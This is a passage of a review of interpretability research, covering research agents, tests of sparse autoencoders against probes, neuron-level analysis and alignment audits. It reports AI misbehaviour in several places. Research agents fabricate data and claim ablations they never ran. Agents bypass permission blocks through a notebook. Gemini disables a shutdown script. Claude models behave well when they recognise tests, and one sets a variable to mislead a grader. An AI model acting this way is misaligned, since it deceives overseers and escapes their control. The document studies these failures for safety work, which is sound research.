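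That is a product team, and an interpretability team that worked the same way would take a different risk. Users can see many of a product's bugs, but an SAE would train normally on mislabeled activations. An agent can write a check that catches the mislabeling, but someone has to know the check is needed.

The best account of agents in interpretability is Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from the time of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire distinguishes agents that build software from agents that run experiments, and found that most existing agents were designed to build software. It built an agent for experiments, called Scribe, and gave it a notebook where it could load a large model once and then try things step by step. In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe the DNA model Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One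 feature it picked responded to the genes for ribosomal RNA, and Goodfire's researchers had already reported the same feature in a paper.

Agents also brought knowledge that the researchers might lack. A machine learning specialist could easily miss why Evo 2 behaves differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent readily recognized them as the three signals that end a gene's protein-coding sequence.

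Goodfire's agents were weakest at judgment. Software can be checked with tests that pass or fail, but no such test shows that an experiment is finished or that its conclusion is right. The agents tended to be too optimistic. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might make up data showing the expected trend. Other agents described a mediocre score as a meaningful signal, built the write-up around the one success in a hundred, or accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error in the code. Using a second model as a critic helped somewhat, and Goodfire expected many of these faults to disappear as models improved. Meanwhile, the need for people to check the work had become the main limit on how many experiments it could run. Goodfire predicted that researchers at all levels would take on more of the work of a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory.

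Goodfire considered a backlog of unchecked experiments less harmful than one of unchecked software, because researchers can work on related questions in the meantime. This is true only while nobody relies on the unchecked results, which is hard to guarantee when agents propose the next experiments based on the last ones.

Agents seem well suited to labeling features, since there are millions of features and the work is tedious, but two papers report mixed results. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a system that proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on new prompts. On Gemma 2 models, it did better than automatic methods that explain a feature in one attempt. *Automating interpretability with agents* examined the explanations that an automatic tool, Delphi, had given for 50 Gemma 2 features and judged 19 of them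 (38%) to be faulty. Puzzlingly, an agent built to correct such faults only matched Delphi's scores, and human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both.

The experts may have been worse at the task, but it seems at least as likely that the score doesn't measure what makes an explanation good. In that case, a better agent would only get better at satisfying the score. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar problem, in which agents claimed to have done ablation studies (removing part of a model to see what changes) when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argued that automating the research won't advance the field unless evaluation is automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

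Agents can already beat experienced people where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. Eight hours is short for research, and the study covered training rather than interpretability, but the result is a reason not to assume that the scientists' share of the work is safe from automation. Deciding what to measure looks safest for now. Anthropic (2026) invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to a paid residency in AI safety in late 2026, without requiring a background in machine learning,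 and wrote that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most.

Agents haven't removed the need for infrastructure engineers either. Agents run more experiments, which take more computing power and produce more data, and the agents themselves need monitoring. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked by their permission settings, and then run the same installation through the notebook. This is a nuisance when the work involves a small open model, but a security problem in an environment that holds the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Anthropic says experience with sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted area, would strengthen an application for its new infrastructure role.

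## Tests of extracted features against simpler methods

Dictionaries take far more compute to train than probes or steering vectors. Until 2025, researchers mostly judged dictionaries by how accurately they reconstructed activations, how few features they needed and how readable those features looked. These measures don't show whether a dictionary was worth the extra compute. After Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, several groups tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on tasks that simpler methods could also do.

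### Detecting harmful requests

The team that had built Gemma Scope tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, March 2025). An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the residual stream, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe that uses only a few SAE features to avoid this and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

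They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to harmful prompts. They also made some prompts harmless while keeping the dangerous words, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contains. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that the probes hadn't seen.

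The score was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single feature from the original SAEs could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 features fit the training set and also handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

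Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing the SAE only on familiar prompts would have made the loss seem negligible. Smith and colleagues suggested two other possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even inside the model. Or the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case a probe limited to a few features would be no more likely to use the relevant ones.

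The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so the SAE could have tied or lost but had almost no room to win. But the SAE also helped the team prepare the data for the ordinary probe. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless collection contained questions, and one of the best features for separating the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, and wasn't sure it would have noticed them with ordinary probes alone.

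DeepMind's researchers gave SAEs lower priority after this, though they said the result wouldn't have been enough by itself. Apollo Research had found that ordinary probes were also better at detecting deception, and another group had found SAEs less effective than existing methods at removing knowledge of bioweapons from a model. SAEs had some successes, such as when few labeled examples were available and SAE features were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Smith and colleagues considered most of the successes niche or contrived, and thought that a big step forward in interpretability should have produced more successes.

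### The same question on 113 datasets

A result on one task may not hold on others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on a Llama model. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda helped write both this paper and DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent, but the code is public.

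For each dataset, the researchers calculated every feature's average activation on the "yes" and "no" examples, took the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference, and trained an SAE probe on those. They then tested whether someone who already had five ordinary methods would benefit from adding this one. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the final test, while the SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. Someone choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and score 0.01 lower on the final test.

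With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected SAE probes on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. This was not very surprising, because ordinary probes already work well when data is plentiful. The researchers then tested scarce data (as few as two examples), imbalanced data (as little as 5% "yes") and mislabeled data (up to half the labels flipped). SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions.

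They also changed the test prompts in eight datasets, for instance by translating them, and SAE probes often performed worse than ordinary probes on the changed prompts. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, had worked across languages.

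Anthropic's researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in October 2024, on a single dataset about biological misuse. They had used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When Kantamneni's team copied this approach on 60 of its datasets, the SAE probes won far more often. The team then built a better opponent, a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

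$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training fits two directions, $q$ for weighting the tokens and $v$ for the property. With this option, the SAE no longer won in more than half of the cases it had won before.

| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
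| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| whole prompt | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or whole prompt | last token or whole prompt | 8.7% |

*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that, throughout the project, an SAE would look promising until the researchers put real effort into a competing method. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win!"

Newer SAEs didn't clearly help either. The team tried eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The labs had spent much of that period making reconstructions more accurate at a given sparsity, but this apparently didn't make SAEs better detectors.

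One exception involved a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and it was often right. Of the labels the researchers checked, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabeled sentences, this single feature did better than a probe on 128 features, which did much better than an ordinary probe. The SAE had learned the feature without seeing the labels, so their mistakes couldn't affect it. But the researchers could also find mislabeled sentences with the ordinary probe, so the SAE wasn't necessary even here.

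### Readable features in a random network

Readable features are weaker evidence than they seem, because an SAE can find them in a network that has learned nothing. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights and got mostly features for single tokens. But in later experiments on larger transformers with random weights, SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automatic interpretability tests as SAEs for trained models did.

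A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover easily named features from a random network, possibly because the text itself has a sparse structure. Any given word or topic is absent from most passages, and a random network may scramble this structure without destroying it. The SAE can then recover features from the text even though the network does nothing useful with them.

Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. For example, when Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested how the model uses its features, which an interpretability score doesn't measure. A high average score can't distinguish these learned features from patterns in the text, so a team that reports one should also report the score for a random network of the same design.

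### Steering

Steering had produced the most striking demonstrations of SAEs, including Golden Gate Claude. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well different methods can make a model work a chosen concept into its answers. It compares SAEs with other methods, including fine-tuning and prompting, which needs no access to the model's internals. Even simple methods outperformed the SAEs.

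The result weakens the case for using SAEs as a general way to control models, but it matters less where prompting isn't an option. For example, an investigator who suspects a model of hiding something can't rely on asking it to stop.

The SAEs may also have done poorly because of how the features were chosen. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labeled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. They call their paper a partial rebuttal, and it is also limited by its reliance on supervision, which SAEs were supposed to do without. However, when they used only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, they still found features with a surprisingly strong causal connection to their labels. They also found that steering may not require very sparse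 dictionaries. If so, a team that wants an SAE for steering may be giving up accuracy for sparsity it doesn't need.

It can be hard to choose the right feature for steering from its description. Goel and colleagues at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features whose standard descriptions looked alike. On a given prompt, only one feature in each group had a steering effect. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed as if they could be about blue, and the researchers had to examine them more closely to tell them apart. A random choice from such a group would be wrong between two thirds and four fifths of the time.

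In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions every method that steers along a direction, with or without an SAE. If directions stand for concepts, making a vector longer should give more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should give both concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each work for their own task but, when added, steer the model toward an unrelated one.

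These vectors show that a model can respond very differently to the same direction at different strengths. Hewitt trained them to behave this way, so they aren't evidence that SAE features do the same. Templeton and colleagues had often set Sonnet's features to several times their highest natural value, where a feature may not have the effect that its meaning at ordinary strength suggests.

### Searching for something nobody has named

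All these tests start from a concept that the researchers can already describe, so they can collect examples of it and train a simpler method to compare with the SAE. Supporters of SAEs object that SAEs are meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. If that is what makes them valuable, a fair test would have researchers search for something they don't already know about.

Anthropic ran such a test in its 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, led by Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they have flaws that the language model can exploit. The researchers taught a model about a set of these flaws and trained it to exploit some of them, which gave it a hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model. They then asked four teams that knew nothing about this training to look for worrying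 behavior and its cause.

Three teams found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit it from the model. The fourth team, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, failed. The game is good evidence that an audit can work and that SAEs can contribute to one, but much weaker evidence that the teams needed SAEs, because the successful teams also had the training data. Semantic search, which finds passages in the data by meaning and doesn't require an SAE, later proved a good alternative in the same game.

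Simpler methods have also worked in other cases where SAE features had succeeded. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the feature that best separated human-written texts from ChatGPT texts in a dataset responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. Researchers had earlier used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

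If a word search could have done the same task, the task was easier than it looked, and the SAE's original success is weaker evidence of what the SAE can do. SAEs still have some practical advantages. A probe gives its user one direction, which may mix several patterns, while an SAE can separate them. For models with public dictionaries, the features already have labels on Neuronpedia, so looking them up takes minutes. An SAE also led OpenAI to its "toxic persona" feature. In exploratory work like this, an SAE seems worth trying if someone else has already trained one, but it is much less certain whether a lab should train a new one for each model.

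### Reading neurons directly

The labs had turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons don't, so researchers can study them directly, without a dictionary.

A neuron in a modern language model can have a large positive or negative activation, and the two may mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

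Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1, an image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds. The superposition hypothesis predicts that they would instead mix unrelated things to save space.

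Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, and Cammarata included it partly because early reviewers wanted a number. Interpretations can also be too generous, because an ingenious person can find a link between almost any two topics. Watching a neuron develop during training is a good check, but it requires copies of the model saved throughout.

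The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues tested the idea more systematically on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. That description calls for caution, because in OpenAI's work with GPT-4 a small rise in loss corresponded to a large cut in training compute.

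Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test isn't very demanding, because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to, so even an overly broad description could pass. Their more convincing test was to write new text from the descriptions. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were badly wrong. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

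### Neurons and features in the same circuit

Researchers at Transluce and Stanford had already compared neurons with SAE features directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and "The parent" to "is". They wanted the smallest set of units that could do this alone, with all the others fixed at their average values. Their measure was

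$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. If, to take invented numbers, the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything fixed and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they fixed the circuit's own units and checked that the preference almost vanished.

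About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, and circuits built from neurons needed no more units than circuits built from SAE features. Neurons, like the probes, had looked worse partly because earlier comparisons had not tested them fairly. Those comparisons had used the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all the neurons, instead of the neurons themselves. This alone made the circuits about 100 times larger. They had also used a less accurate method for estimating which units matter.

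Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's experiment on cities, states and capitals. They found small groups of neurons that represented the state, the intermediate step between city and capital, and could change the model's answer by steering them. Verb agreement and capitals are both simple tasks, but neither analysis required training a dictionary, and there was no reconstruction error to leave part of the circuit unexplained.

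### How many neurons it takes

The group inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%, with all other neurons set to zero. In each of the four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

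| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's model is also unusual in being a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Goodfire had left one expert, which handles every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model needed 12–18% of its active neurons, depending on the ranking method, compared with Goodfire's 7.8%. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. That claim is separate because a model could use very many neurons on each token and each could still be easy to interpret.

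This table has hundreds of thousands of neurons and the verb circuit had 200 because the two tests had different requirements. Arora's team needed to preserve only the choice between two verb forms, and it kept the other neurons at their averages. The newer test required the model to keep nearly all its ability to predict text. Neurons may be enough for a researcher with one specific question, but a full account of what a model does on a token would include 286,000 of them. A dictionary gives a much shorter account. Anthropic's largest one for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, though it missed about a fifth of what the MLPs computed.

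*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides may be partly right. Linsefors expects models to compress many features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The neurons could then be readable even if the stream still needed a dictionary. The large dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 both decomposed the stream, so Cammarata's evidence about neurons doesn't by itself show that those dictionaries are unnecessary.

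Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic and one of them in its fellows program, also defended neurons as units of analysis in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron made "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for Saint John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

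*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons in some of the same ways as SAEs. It reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering. They also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in fine-tuned models, the kind of search SAEs were supposed to be best at.

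## From complete reverse engineering to safety audits of new models

Whether neurons or dictionaries are the better units matters most to researchers who want to reverse engineer a whole model. By the end of 2026, complete reverse engineering was no longer the main goal of two of the three large programs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of goal on December 1, 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Both teams now choose projects largely by whether they could make AI safer soon. At Anthropic, much of this work goes into alignment audits, in which investigators look for hidden or unwanted goals and behavior in a model, often before its release.

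### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

DeepMind's team took its main example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. The result was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave when it thought a situation was real.

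Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering. According to Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}})$$

When edited with a vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and vectors from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite years of work on SAEs.

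The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the vector only partly removed the model's suspicion and an edit can also cause bad behavior as a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call it a core difficulty to tell whether bad behavior comes from reduced suspicion or from a side effect of the edit. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from *mentioning* tests but did not make it blackmail anyone, so the lack of such mentions was weak evidence that an edit had worked. Still, the check gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0% before releasing the model.

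### DeepMind's proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by progress in ambitious reverse engineering, including their own. The errors in dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a model, the model often compensates, which makes the results hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, and most existing techniques work poorly on both. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, arrives in two to five years.

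As models improved, the team also had more to study. In 2023, researchers could hardly investigate how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested, because models rarely suspected this.

To avoid fooling itself, the team relies mainly on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that track progress toward a goal for future ones. If the goal is for future models to behave the same in tests as elsewhere, a proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently in tests and try to make it behave consistently. The researchers also ask whether success on a proxy task would change their minds about the larger goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a model that lies strategically.

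They regretted not having worked this way with SAEs. For much of 2024 they had measured how accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and they felt that in the first six months they had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. They learned much more from the practical tests in which SAEs lost to simpler probes.

A proxy task can also test researchers' understanding of a model. In a project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked to go over its earlier work. When the base model continued from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking too. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but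 failed to do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which would have been unlikely if the guess were wrong.

DeepMind's team also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. In one example, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told the model that it would be shut down before finishing them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The researchers did not examine the model's internals, and they acknowledge that this approach is broader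 than mechanistic interpretability.

The two labs disagree somewhat about how much freedom researchers should have. DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and doesn't want to focus on them too early. Nanda and colleagues think this approach suits Lindsey's team partly because the team is among the first to look inside each new Claude model, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting. Most outside researchers don't have that advantage.

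### Anthropic's change a year later

Lindsey writes that Anthropic historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on research it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing models' internal processing at different levels of abstraction.

One reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less effective safeguard. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect activations could partly make up for this, and OpenAI already uses activation probes in its internal monitoring.

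The other pressure comes from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Someone has to find out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

These reasons make the work urgent, but they don't show that decomposing models was a mistake. A complete account of Claude's mechanisms would be ideal for such an investigation. The team presumably doesn't expect to have one within 18 months, though, and it has incidents to explain now.

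### Training Claude to describe its own activations

An SAE describes an activation as a list of features, each of which somebody still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, skipped that step by putting ordinary text in the middle of an autoencoder. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study:

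- The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
- The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer that the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

If $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the description, training minimizes the average of

$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

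where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns in the usual way, from pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer chooses words, so it learns from rewards instead. Suppose it writes three descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Training then makes descriptions like the last one more likely and those like the first less so.

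Nothing in this objective requires $z$ to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The team prevented this by first training both modules on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by adding a penalty on how far the verbalizer could drift. After the summaries alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%. (The Sonnet dictionaries of 2024 explained at least 65%, although on a different model.)

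The two modules might still have developed a private code inside readable sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The larger problem is that the verbalizer often produces false claims, and training did not make them rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, its description included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred across several tokens. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, because there is no original to compare with the verbalizer's descriptions of what Claude is thinking.

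### What the autoencoders found in Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation Opus answered in Russian, and the NLA showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Four conversations in other languages followed the same pattern.

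Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is one of the strongest results in the paper because the NLA led the team to a specific prediction that they could check without it. The result also came from an open-ended search, and it is hard to see what an investigator would have known to look for with a probe beforehand.

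In a second case, investigators gave Opus a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool and registered the mismatch only when it answered. The team then confirmed the early calculation with an older and slower method, an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends with 91" already active on the original question.

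Other readings are harder to confirm. During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a task that forbade macros and set a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned such an intention. That description fits the behavior well, but the verbalizer might have produced a plausible story from what it had learned about such situations.

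The researchers searched most systematically for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested. For each conversation, they chose 50 random tokens from Opus's responses and flagged the conversation as "aware" if the NLA's description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Opus had never voiced a suspicion.

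They couldn't observe whether Opus believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. Steering Opus toward the idea of a test raised its measured awareness of being tested, and steering it away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite prompts to look more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks Opus's suspicion, but the percentages mean little because they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens.

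The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus wrote that it was suspicious in more conversations than the NLA flagged. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and Opus voiced its suspicion in only a small part of them. If a sign of suspicion were visible on 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But the NLA showed no suspicion even on the tokens right next to the written suspicion, so a larger sample wouldn't solve the whole problem.

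### A harder version of the auditing game

The team also returned to the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. This time the auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented flaws in reward models.

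Agents with an NLA did this without seeing the training data, something Anthropic had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. An SAE trained on general text didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. But when an agent could search just the documents from early training, it usually found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing.

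The result depended on the choice of layer. The team trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. At the layer the team normally used, two-thirds of the way through, an NLA's output mentioned specific habits but never reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer. The team had also made the NLA from copies of the misaligned model, as it would in a real audit, so the NLA's weights contained some knowledge of the documents.

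In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible. This alternative to the NLA addresses the problem of invented claims by producing examples instead of explanations, and anyone can check the examples by running the original model on them. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the method reproduced activations better than an NLA did, and its texts activated 89% of SAE features it had not seen in training. A person or another model still has to work out what the examples have in common, which is the step that NLAs were meant to remove.

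### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model keeps a small set of concepts available to reason with and put into words, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. They found these concepts with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. They compared this division to the one between thoughts people can report and unconscious processing, but took no position on whether models have experiences.

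An older tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into scores for each possible word, as the model does with its final activation. This works badly if the middle layers represent things differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the computation, one nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$, records how the final layer moves in response, and averages over many positions and texts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$, and the word scores for an activation $h_\ell$ are

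$$\text{scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores.

Take a made-up model with two dimensions, in which the final layer says "Paris" along the first and "France" along the second. A middle-layer activation is (3, 1), so the logit lens would read "Paris". Suppose that, on average, a nudge of 1 in the first dimension moves the final layer by (0.2, 1), and a nudge of 1 in the second moves it by (0, 0.5). Then

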